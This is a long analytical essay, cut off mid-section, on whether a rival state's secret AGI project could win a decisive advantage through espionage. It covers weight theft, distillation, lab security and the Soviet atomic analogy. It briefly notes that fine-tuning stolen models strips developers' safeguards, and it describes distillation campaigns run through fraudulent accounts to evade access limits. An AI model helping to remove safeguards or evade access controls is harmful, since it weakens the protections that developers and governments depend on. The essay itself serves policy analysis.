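# Could a rival state's secret AGI project win a decisive advantage through espionage and a short lead?

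## The scenario and the conditions it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several large companies are trying to build it, and some governments have begun to treat the effort as a contest between states. Much of the worry about that contest is that the first side to reach AGI could use its head start to dominate everyone else. In a narrower version of this scenario, a state works in secret, steals part of what it knows from the leading laboratories, and reaches AGI only days or months before anyone else.

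### The scenario

In this invented example, two companies in one country each have an AI model that does most of their researchers' work. Both employ thousands of people and sell access to slightly older models. A third project, in another state, uses data centres that the military runs under a cover name. Its engineers have built much of what they use, and the state's intelligence service has supplied the rest: some training code two years ago, notes on a method that neither company has published, and last month one company's best model. The state's leaders believe that whoever finishes first can dictate terms to the others. The companies' government suspects that such a project exists but doesn't know how far along it is.

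The stolen model is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips. The unpublished method is an algorithmic secret, an undisclosed way of training or running AI more effectively. Neither is much use without compute, the computing capacity available to train and run AI models, which spies cannot steal by copying files.

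Everyone in the example is racing towards superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, and researchers disagree about whether it would last days or decades. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

Writers define AGI differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. Months of work could separate the two thresholds, so when two projects are a few days apart, the choice of definition might decide which counts as first. Lead time avoids this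 problem because it is the time the trailing project needs to reach the leader's current capability, whatever that capability is called. A short lead here means a lead time of days to a few months.

### What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for the winner's position is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" high enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same wording. Bostrom distinguishes having this advantage from using it, as does Katja Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes on the chapter for an online reading group. A project might decline to use its advantage, or it might go on to form a "singleton", a single agency strong enough to solve all the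 world's major coordination problems.

This is a very demanding standard. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and in the discussion under Grace's notes one reader argued that it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and continually replenishing its stock. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would mainly have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. We can't know who is right, but if the second reader is even roughly right, sole possession of the strongest weapon in existence was not enough to meet the standard.

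Later writers have tightened the definition in ways that matter for a short lead. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a technology confers such an advantage depends on the holder's situation, so one that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It adds that dominating may be much harder than threatening destruction, since the dominant power may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. Among nuclear powers, the most important of these moves is nuclear retaliation, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says superintelligence would have to undermine a rival's ability to threaten it credibly. That ability rests on second-strike capability, which means being able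 to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. A state that could switch off its rival's power grid but could not find its rival's submarines would therefore lack a decisive strategic advantage.

An ordinary lead is not a decisive advantage. A company with the best model earns more money, and an air force with better aircraft wins more battles, but their rivals survive and can respond. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence to bring "complete dominance", grants in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a country can fall behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth and make up for it elsewhere. Extraordinary AI is not enough by itself either. Grace notes that copies of one AI system might outperform the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners would control different copies.

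The size of the capability gap matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels and suggest that there may be no single decisive level. A project at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but fail against one at level 29. Whether a project that is days ahead could win a decisive advantage therefore depends almost entirely on whether it can advance many levels in those days.

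### Five conditions

Amadori and colleagues call the standard argument for racing the dominance doctrine. The argument runs as follows. AI comes to do most AI research, which sharply speeds up progress, and the gap between the leader and everyone else then widens automatically. The leader uses its better AI to develop new weapons and defences, and can eventually neutralise its opponents with little effort or risk to itself. A secret project that relies partly on stolen knowledge needs each of these steps to happen, and it needs several other things as well. All five of the following conditions have to be met.

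The scenario requires spies to steal something that saves the rival project significant time, and the project must be able to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who warn about stolen weights, likewise note that a competitor can catch up this way only if it is skilled enough to run the model and improve it further.

The project must stay secret until its lead is too large to undo. Secrecy need not be total, since it may be enough for rivals to misjudge the project's scale or progress. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought that very large projects may be easy to monitor, while small ones that set out to be secret are hard to trace. A state probably needs a large project to win a race against the richest companies in the world, so it may struggle to keep that project secret.

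The scenario requires the secret project to gain a growing lead, which theft alone can't provide. Copying a rival's best model only brings the project level with the rival, which is already working on the next one. Aschenbrenner suggests that China might get ahead by stealing an automated AI researcher, using it to start its own intelligence explosion, and running it with less caution than the Americans.

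An old objection to the idea that one project could pull away from everyone else is that new technologies usually spread, and a small group that keeps one to itself does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made this argument in a guest passage in Grace's notes. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. By the same rough arithmetic, a state with a hundred billion dollars would need about a hundredfold jump, which is far less absurd but still enormous. Another reader replied that Christiano had set the bar too high, since a project that could overpower the armies that matter would not have to outproduce the world economy. That reply only helps if a lead in AI can be turned into military force.

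For its lead to be decisive, the state must turn better AI into power that an opponent cannot ignore, such as the ability to disable networks, weapons in sufficient numbers, or defences that make retaliation pointless. Some of these are software and could arrive quickly, but others need factories.

The defenders also have to fail. If they detect the project, they could speed up their own work, tighten security at their laboratories, steal the rival's work in turn, or sabotage or bomb its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that foresees being dominated to consider both sabotage and military strikes. The defenders might fail because they never notice the project, or because they notice it but cannot agree on a response in the days they have.

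### Multiplying the odds

The scenario can be unlikely even if each of its five conditions is likely to hold. If, for illustration, the conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about 17 per cent. It would be about 33 per cent if each had an 80 per cent chance, and about 59 per cent if each had a 90 per cent chance.

But independence is a poor assumption, because a very fast takeoff would make several of the conditions more likely at once. News of the project would have less time to leak, a lead of a few days would mean a larger gap in capability, and governments would have less time to respond. The next set of numbers, also invented, is based on the assumptions that a fast and a slow takeoff are equally likely and that the five conditions are independent once the speed is known.

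| Condition | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft works | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Secrecy holds | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| The lead grows | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| The lead becomes power | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| The defenders fail | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| All five | 46% | 4% | 25% |

The averages are still 70 per cent, but the chance that all the conditions hold has risen from 17 to 25 per cent. On these numbers, someone confident of a slow takeoff should put the risk near 4 per cent and someone confident of a fast one near 46, even if they agree about nearly everything else.

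Individual cells are debatable. For example, a fast takeoff may not help turn a lead into power, since a takeoff of one week leaves no time to build anything. Setting that cell to 50 per cent lowers the fast-takeoff total from 46 to about 26 per cent.

Some of the conditions also make others less likely. More compute and staff help a lead grow but make the project harder to hide, so multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities gives too high a figure. A sound estimate uses the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. This is hard because it requires imagining in some detail a world where the theft succeeded and nobody found out. Even a careful estimate covers only this route. A state could also gain a decisive advantage without stealing anything, or after its secret had leaked to a government that did not believe it.

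### Who is ahead, and by how much

A lead of days can belong to either side, which gives three cases.

When the defender leads by days, the secret project has to overtake it to win. It could do so by taking more risks, using more compute or stealing again, or it could pull ahead while the defender stops to check that its own system is safe. The defender may not realise how small its lead is.

If the secret project leads by days, the defenders must catch up, find the project and stop it, or hold out against whatever it can do in the meantime. If the two sides are level, the outcome could depend on something small, such as a lucky experiment, a failed training run, or a greater willingness to skip tests.

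Probably no one could tell these cases apart at the time. Public comparisons measure gaps in months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, for example, puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones. These comparisons also exclude secret models, which outsiders cannot test. The secret project has better information because its spies are inside the other side's laboratories, but a stolen file shows only the victim's progress at the time of the theft and may be out of date. The defender may have to prepare for all three cases at once.

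Most published arguments also concern leads longer than a few days. Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month one, and he thinks "mere months" could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. Whether a lead of days could be decisive depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Bostrom's chapter centers on this comparison between the length of the lead and the length of the takeoff.

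### The two countries in the story

In the literature, the United States is usually the defender and China the rival that steals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the view that one state, "typically the US", ought to race, and the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

Recent accusations partly support casting China as the rival state. In September 2026, three American agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) said that China-based companies were distilling leading American models, which means training a model on another model's outputs to reproduce some of its abilities (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, by Buckley and Barnes, cites unnamed officials outside China who say that the Ministry of State Security,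 China's main spy agency, has a team working to obtain advanced chips. These activities still fall short of a secret AGI programme. A 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was then racing to AGI.

Beijing can tell the same story with the roles reversed. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to China's critical infrastructure, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China. American officials call the chip-buying effort espionage, but Buckley and Barnes report that the Chinese term is "counter-blockade" work, a response to American export controls. Chinese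 readers can also find Americans discussing domination in print. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urging democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible US national project that would automate AI development and then other technologies in pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage. The paper opposes the plan but says that some key decision makers take it seriously.

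The scenario is a little simpler if the secret project is American. It would start ahead and have less need to steal, and most of China's leading companies release their best models for anyone to download, as 80,000 Hours points out. The theft condition therefore mostly no longer applies, but the other four do, with China as the defender.

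## What a rival state can steal from an AI laboratory, and what has been taken

Theft helps the secret project only if it obtains something it lacks and can use. An AI laboratory has four things worth taking: its models' weights, its unpublished methods, its models' outputs, and its staff's skills. What the project would still need depends on which of these it takes.

### Model weights

Weights are the obvious target because they hold the results of an enormous amount of work. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, notes that a trained model is a single computer file somewhere in the laboratory, and argues that obtaining it is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND, an American policy research institute, was more cautious in a passage that *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024)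 quotes. It says the weights embody the compute, prepared data and algorithmic improvements used in training, and that in some cases, "though not all", a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost.

A thief who has a model's file can use all of the model's capabilities, but the file doesn't explain how the laboratory made the model. The laboratory's staff still have the training code, the data and the record of failed experiments, which they will use to build the next model. The thief can adapt the stolen model by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples, but the result is still a version of the old model. Fine-tuning can also remove the developer's safeguards without hurting the model's performance, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024).

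A model that can do AI research, like the one in the scenario, is a partial exception, because the thief could use it to work on the missing methods and even on its own successor. The speed of this research depends on how many copies the thief can run. A single copy needs relatively few chips, but a laboratory that has automated its research might run many thousands of copies at once. A thief with a tenth of the victim's compute could run about a tenth as many, if its software were equally efficient and it set aside the same share of its chips to run them.

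### Algorithmic secrets

A state that steals a training method can use it on its own chips for every later model. If an unpublished method halved the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a state that stole it and had 50,000 chips could train models that had previously required 100,000. Methods are also hard to guard. Some are short enough to explain in a conversation, and many employees have to know them to do their jobs, whereas a laboratory can try to keep its weights in a few well-protected places.

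The thief still has to get the compute and the data. It may also lack practical details, since a document can describe a method correctly but omit the settings that make it work in a very large training run. A team that has never used the method would have to find those settings by experiment, which takes chips and time.

A rival state could also target designs for AI hardware and for the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. These could help it build better data centres, but a chip design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip.

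### Model outputs

A developer can distill a stronger model without a break-in, by asking it a large number of questions and training on the answers. These give the developer worked examples of good reasoning or programming, which would be expensive to produce by hand. They don't include the stronger model's weights or the methods used to train it, and the developer needs a reasonably capable model of its own to start with.

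The biggest limitation of distillation for a secret project is that it only works on models the project can query, so a laboratory that withholds more gives its rivals less to learn from. In the invented example, the two companies sell access to slightly older models and use their best ones internally. Distilling the older models might help the state's engineers close much of the gap, but it would be a poor way to overtake the companies.

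Distillation is also an ordinary technique. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the US Senate in April that large AI companies routinely distil their best models into cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash series (Toner, 2026). Academics and other outside researchers distil the companies' models too, and most people in the field consider this legitimate within limits.

### People and what they know

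Some of a laboratory's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot fully write it down. An engineer who has looked after several very large training runs may notice early that one is going wrong, but may struggle to turn that judgement into instructions for someone else. A state can acquire this skill by hiring the engineer, which is often legal. According to the US Justice Department's 2025 press release *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, China has set up "talent programs" that offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds or laboratory space in exchange for passing on what they know.

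A recruit brings only part of a laboratory's knowledge. Large laboratories divide their work among many teams, so someone who understands one part of the training process may know little about the rest. Recruits also leave their colleagues and tools behind, and their knowledge becomes outdated because they don't learn about later experiments. A spy who stays in the job can keep reporting, but can't help the secret project's engineers in person when something breaks.

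People from a laboratory are probably most useful to a rival state when it also has stolen material. Someone who has worked with a training system can explain what its documents leave out, and the documents can fill in what that person has forgotten or never learned. Similarly, the atomic secrets that Soviet spies collected in the 1940s went to physicists who could interpret them.

### How well the laboratories can defend themselves

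Whether a laboratory is secure depends on who is attacking it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, therefore defines five security levels by the class of attacker each should stop. A laboratory at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should hold against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 against the ordinary operations of the most capable states. Only level 5 should hold when one of those states makes the theft a top priority.

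A state that expected AGI to bring dominance would presumably make stealing the model weights a top priority. A laboratory at security level 3 could therefore be far more secure than most companies and still lose its weights to that state. According to *Certified Safe*, RAND concluded in 2024 that AI laboratories' security practices were insufficient and that even large investments might not keep out the best-resourced attackers.

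The laboratories' own targets were lower than level 5. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* quotes Anthropic's safety policy of the time, which called for security strong enough that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights". This applied to models in the company's third risk category, such as those that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The wording puts the main target at about the middle of RAND's scale, and outsiders had no simple way to check whether the company met it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks like this in 2025, but note that most of the industry's risk management remains voluntary.

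More recent expert opinion is not much more reassuring. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of more than 20 people from industry, government and research. They write that the laboratories face threats from states that no single company can handle. The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, so they probably did not trust the laboratories to keep such states out. They also wanted governments to share classified intelligence with the companies and to pay for protection that no company can justify commercially. Tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, which engineers still have to design and build, ranked eighth.

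Three of these writers work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that it could profit if people follow their advice. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The agreement with RAND's 2024 report is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav helped write both. The main claim is still plausible, because private companies rarely have to defend themselves alone against a major state's best intelligence officers and are unlikely to be good at it.

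### What a court has established: the Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 until the spring of 2023, he copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account. The 2025 indictment put the number at more than 1,000 files. The Justice Department's statement on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, cites more than two thousand pages. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said at trial he had moved more than 500 files.

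The material described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The Justice Department did not mention model weights in its description of the stolen secrets. The material would have helped someone build a supercomputer for training models, and Ding wanted to build one. While still at Google he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document quoted by Mint refers to Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

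In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In June the judge, Vince Chhabria, refused to overturn the trade-secret convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

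The second ruling depended partly on timing, because prosecutors had to show what Ding intended when he copied the files. Months later, in late 2023, he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and said that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing power. By the end of that year, Chhabria wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The judge also saw no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government or that he planned to give it the secrets.

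On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding also has to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and in October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

A court has established that one employee of a leading AI company could take a large amount of valuable material over most of a year, but not that a state sent him. There is also little sign that the theft helped anyone. *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes Ding's lawyer telling the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". A defence lawyer has reason to say this, but it is consistent with the fact that Ding's company, Zhisuan, is now defunct. Ding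 seems to have been an entrepreneur working for himself. It is more worrying that an intelligence service could have obtained the same files by recruiting someone in his position, and could have had a project ready to use them.

### What companies and governments allege: distillation

The accusations about distillation involve much larger numbers and a lower standard of proof. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Most of the activity targeted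 programming and the use of software tools, while DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning.

OpenAI made a similar complaint that month to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a national security journal.

Both companies can see their own customer records, so they are well placed to count suspicious requests. Linking those requests to a particular Chinese firm is harder, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' claims. The accusers also compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic accepts that distillation itself is legitimate, but complains that the three firms broke its terms of service and its ban on access from certain regions. Fortune (2026) asked where the offence ends and standard industry practice begins.

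The White House took up the charge on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) referred to "China-backed actors", but in the sentence PC Gamer quotes from the memo, Kratsios wrote only of "foreign entities, principally based in China". A company can be based in China without acting for the Chinese government.

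In a joint advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the NSA (the US electronic intelligence agency) and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) named six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. That is a more serious claim than the one in the memo, but it is not a claim that the government ordered the activity.

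The agencies also argued, as CNN quotes them, that the scale of the campaigns shows distillation to be "the critical core" of the firms' model development. But a high volume of requests suggests only that the firms found the answers useful. We can't infer from it how much worse their models would have been without them. Billions of tokens is also small next to the trillions that developers use in the initial training of a large model. Distilled answers may matter far more than their volume suggests, since developers tend to use them in the later stages of training, where quality matters most. Showing this would require comparing models trained with and without them.

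China rejects all of this, and its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander". In September an embassy spokesperson called the talk of distillation a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry, and Mao Ning of the foreign ministry complained of "unfounded accusations" and credited that progress to self-reliance. In CNN's account, neither official addresses the specific figures. The better argument for the Chinese firms is that distillation is common practice, which Toner and Anthropic both concede. But the Americans also object to the false accounts and the evasion of restrictions. Even the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, implied that some distillation is not theft when he threatened sanctions only for distillation that is covert, industrial in scale and crosses "the line into IP theft".

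The alleged conduct is quite different from the secret project in the scenario. The six are commercial firms accused of copying products already on sale, and leading Chinese companies mostly publish their best models. A state project could use the same technique and the published models, but neither would reveal what the American laboratories are keeping secret.

### The missing case: stolen weights

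Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case seems to have come to light since. But according to CNN, Google's threat intelligence team reported in September 2026 that attackers were increasingly going after AI models and source code, and it listed model weights among the valuable targets.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. A company that notices might keep quiet to protect its reputation, and a government that finds out through its own spies might keep quiet to protect them. A thief state that wants to use the model in secret has the strongest reason to stay silent. Criminals would be more likely to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and either would tend to expose the theft.

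The absence of public reports that a state has stolen a leading model's weights is more reassuring if such thefts usually become public. Suppose someone starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that such a theft has happened. If nine in ten thefts became public, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent. If only one in five did, the estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent. These figures are invented, but the second case seems closer to the truth for a careful state.

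Recent thefts are also less likely to have surfaced than old ones. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, about 22 months after his first upload. They alleged that he had tried to hide his activities, for example by having an intern use his badge to make him seem to be at the office. A state's spies would probably hide theirs better. By the agencies' dating, the distillation campaigns had run for more than a year before Anthropic described them publicly. A state that wanted only a short lead might achieve its aim before the theft became public.

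If the American accusations are right, the Chinese firms that used thousands of fraudulent accounts to query Claude probably didn't have the weights of the models they were querying. With Claude's weights and enough chips, they could have generated as many answers as they liked without the accounts. This is indirect evidence against a widespread theft of weights. It is weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which might well keep stolen weights from commercial firms whose staff talk, travel and publish.

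## How much time stolen knowledge saves

The usual historical comparison is the Soviet theft of American atomic secrets in the 1940s. It is a favorable case for spying, because the spies obtained a great deal and the weapon they described worked, but historians disagree about how much time the theft saved. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that looks for lessons in the case, covers both sides.

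### The Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall were the two most important spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Fuchs was a theoretical physicist and German communist who had fled from the Nazis to England. He began working on nuclear weapons there, offered information to the Soviets, and kept spying after he joined the project in America. Hall, also a communist and the project's youngest physicist, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

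Those pages included the design of the plutonium bomb that the Americans dropped on Nagasaki, which used conventional explosives to compress a plutonium core. Two spies supplied the design separately, which made the Soviets more confident that it was not FBI disinformation. That mattered to the programme's leaders, who had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. The design also helped the Soviets cope with a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, whose world supply the Western allies had tried to corner. The poorer ore that remained was good enough for making plutonium, but it would have made the simpler uranium bomb slow and expensive to build.

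Some of the help came from the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the American government published in August 1945. It deliberately left out important details, but the Soviets used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for their engineers. The spies' documents filled some of the gaps. Stalin decided to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. On 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

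The historian David Holloway wrote that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which would mean espionage saved two to three years. He thought it could have saved more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to the reports they received during the war. He also thought that Soviet scientists could use the material only because their own physics was already advanced.

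Another historian, Michael Gordin, considers it an open question whether the spying saved any time, because the Soviets checked and rechecked the stolen data and adapted it to their own conditions. But he concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty".

A theft could remove the risk of a long delay without reducing the average time a project needs. Suppose a project has five promising methods, only one of which works, and each takes a month to try. Trying them one at a time takes three months on average and five at worst. Now suppose a spy sends a note naming the right method, and the engineers spend two months making sure the note is genuine before spending a month trying the method. They still need three months in total, but they no longer risk needing four or five.

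*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* offers two replies to Gordin. First, checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, so it is natural to assume that espionage saved some time, even though Holloway's estimate of two to three years looks like a subjective guess. Second, certainty is valuable apart from any time saved. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. The bomb was only one of his reasons, so it is hard to say how much spies contributed to the Korean War. Still, it seems right that a government that knows it will soon have a weapon can take risks it would avoid if it were only hoping for one.

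### How far the comparison holds

The most obvious difference is that the Soviets still had to build the bomb after stealing its design, whereas stolen weights can run at once on suitable chips. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing the material for the bombs, and no document could spare the Soviets that work. Stolen weights are also quicker to check. The Soviet physicists could only be certain the design worked by exploding a bomb, but engineers can give a stolen model thousands of tasks in an afternoon. They might miss a fault the victim had planted, but they would soon know roughly what the model could do.

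On the other hand, a bomb design from 1945 still produced a formidable weapon in 1949, while a four-year-old AI model would be almost useless in a race to superintelligence. The Soviets also didn't need to come first. Hall said he wanted to make sure that the Soviet Union would not be "subjected to blackmail" at a peace conference. The 1949 test ended the American monopoly but didn't give the Soviets one of their own, which is closer to what the secret project needs.

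The time that theft saves also depends on how quickly the thief would have caught up without it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that leads in AI disappear within months. If a project would catch up in six months anyway, stealing its rival's current model can save it at most six months. However, the percentages cannot be converted directly into months, and some of the catching up may have depended on copied outputs.

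Tacit knowledge is also harder to steal. The Soviets struggled with this even when they brought home agents who had worked on the American project. A lack of trust limited how useful two of them, George Koval and Oscar Seborer, could be. In AI research, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of "taste", the sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. The better the leading project's taste is, the less its documents will help a rival. Simple ideas are much easier to steal, so spying matters most if progress depends on a few key insights and least if it depends on building ever larger versions of models that everyone already understands.

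That argument assumes people are doing the research. Once AI systems do most of it, a stolen model can supply some of the skill itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI systems may be able to provide the expertise a thief needs, including for running the stolen model. How much a model could contribute depends on what it is good at. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes a model called Agent-2 that is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. But its research taste only matches that of a scientist in roughly the bottom quarter of the company that built it. A thief with such a model would gain the equivalent of thousands of excellent engineers but would still need people who could decide what research to pursue.

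A thief might also run out of time to learn. In an online discussion about slow takeoffs, one reader pointed out that thirty years was plenty of time to understand and copy stolen knowledge during the Industrial Revolution. If AI made everything ten to a hundred times faster, those thirty years would shrink to between three years and about four months. The reader doubted that a slower team could learn to use the leader's code as skilfully as the leader did in that time. Someone replied that learning would probably speed up too, since AI could automate much of the testing and fine-tuning, but granted that engineers might still need time to develop an intuition for the new system. That time would matter if the lead were only days. AI can read a million lines of code overnight, but the people running a secret project still have to decide whether to trust what they have stolen and reorganise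 their work around it.

### The thief's compute

Compute is likely to be the greatest limit on a thief with good engineers. Suppose the secret project steals an automated AI researcher from a company with five times as many chips, so the project can run only a fifth as many copies. Suppose also that research speed is proportional to the number of copies, and that the two sides are exactly level when the stolen model starts running.

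Thirty days after the theft, the company has made 30 days of progress, and the project has made as much as the company makes in six. The project would need 120 days at its own speed to cover the 24-day difference, so a month after the theft erased its lead, the company is four months ahead.

Assuming that speed rises in proportion to the number of copies is probably too pessimistic for the thief, because extra researchers tend to get in each other's way or wait for the same experiments. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of a later model do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirtyfold, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. If five times as many copies make the company only twice as fast, then after 30 days the project has done what the company did in its first 15, and it needs another 30 days to reach the point where the company is now. The lead time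 still grows, but by one day per day instead of four.

A thief could also devote a larger share of its chips than its victim does to running the stolen model. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain at one stage uses 6 per cent of its compute to run its AI researchers and 25 per cent for their experiments. A thief with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute could run as many researchers by using 30 per cent of its own, but matching the experiments would take another 125 per cent, which is more than it has. Many of its researchers would therefore have to wait to test their ideas.

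The thief in this scenario is usually China, and the compute gap is one of America's main advantages. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models and claims that democracies have a "substantial lead" in it. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it competes with Chinese laboratories and supports the export controls that help maintain the lead. *AI 2027* takes a similar view, and its Russian subplot is a more extreme example. Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no significant AGI project that could use them.

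Stolen methods could make up for some of the missing chips, just as the stolen plutonium design helped the Soviets get round their shortage of good uranium. Aschenbrenner thinks American algorithmic secrets could be worth a tenfold increase in compute to China, or more. He estimates that better methods make compute about three times as effective every year, so two years of secret progress would make it roughly ten times as effective.

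At the same rate, rivals who are almost level would gain much less from theft. A project three months behind on methods would gain the equivalent of only about a third more compute. If AI had already made research ten times faster, three months of methods would be worth about eighteen times more compute, provided that progress did not slow down as the easier improvements ran out. Theft is therefore most valuable to a project that is far behind or one that steals during a very fast takeoff.

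### From level to ahead

Since copying a rival's best model brings the thief level at most, it needs some other advantage to get ahead.

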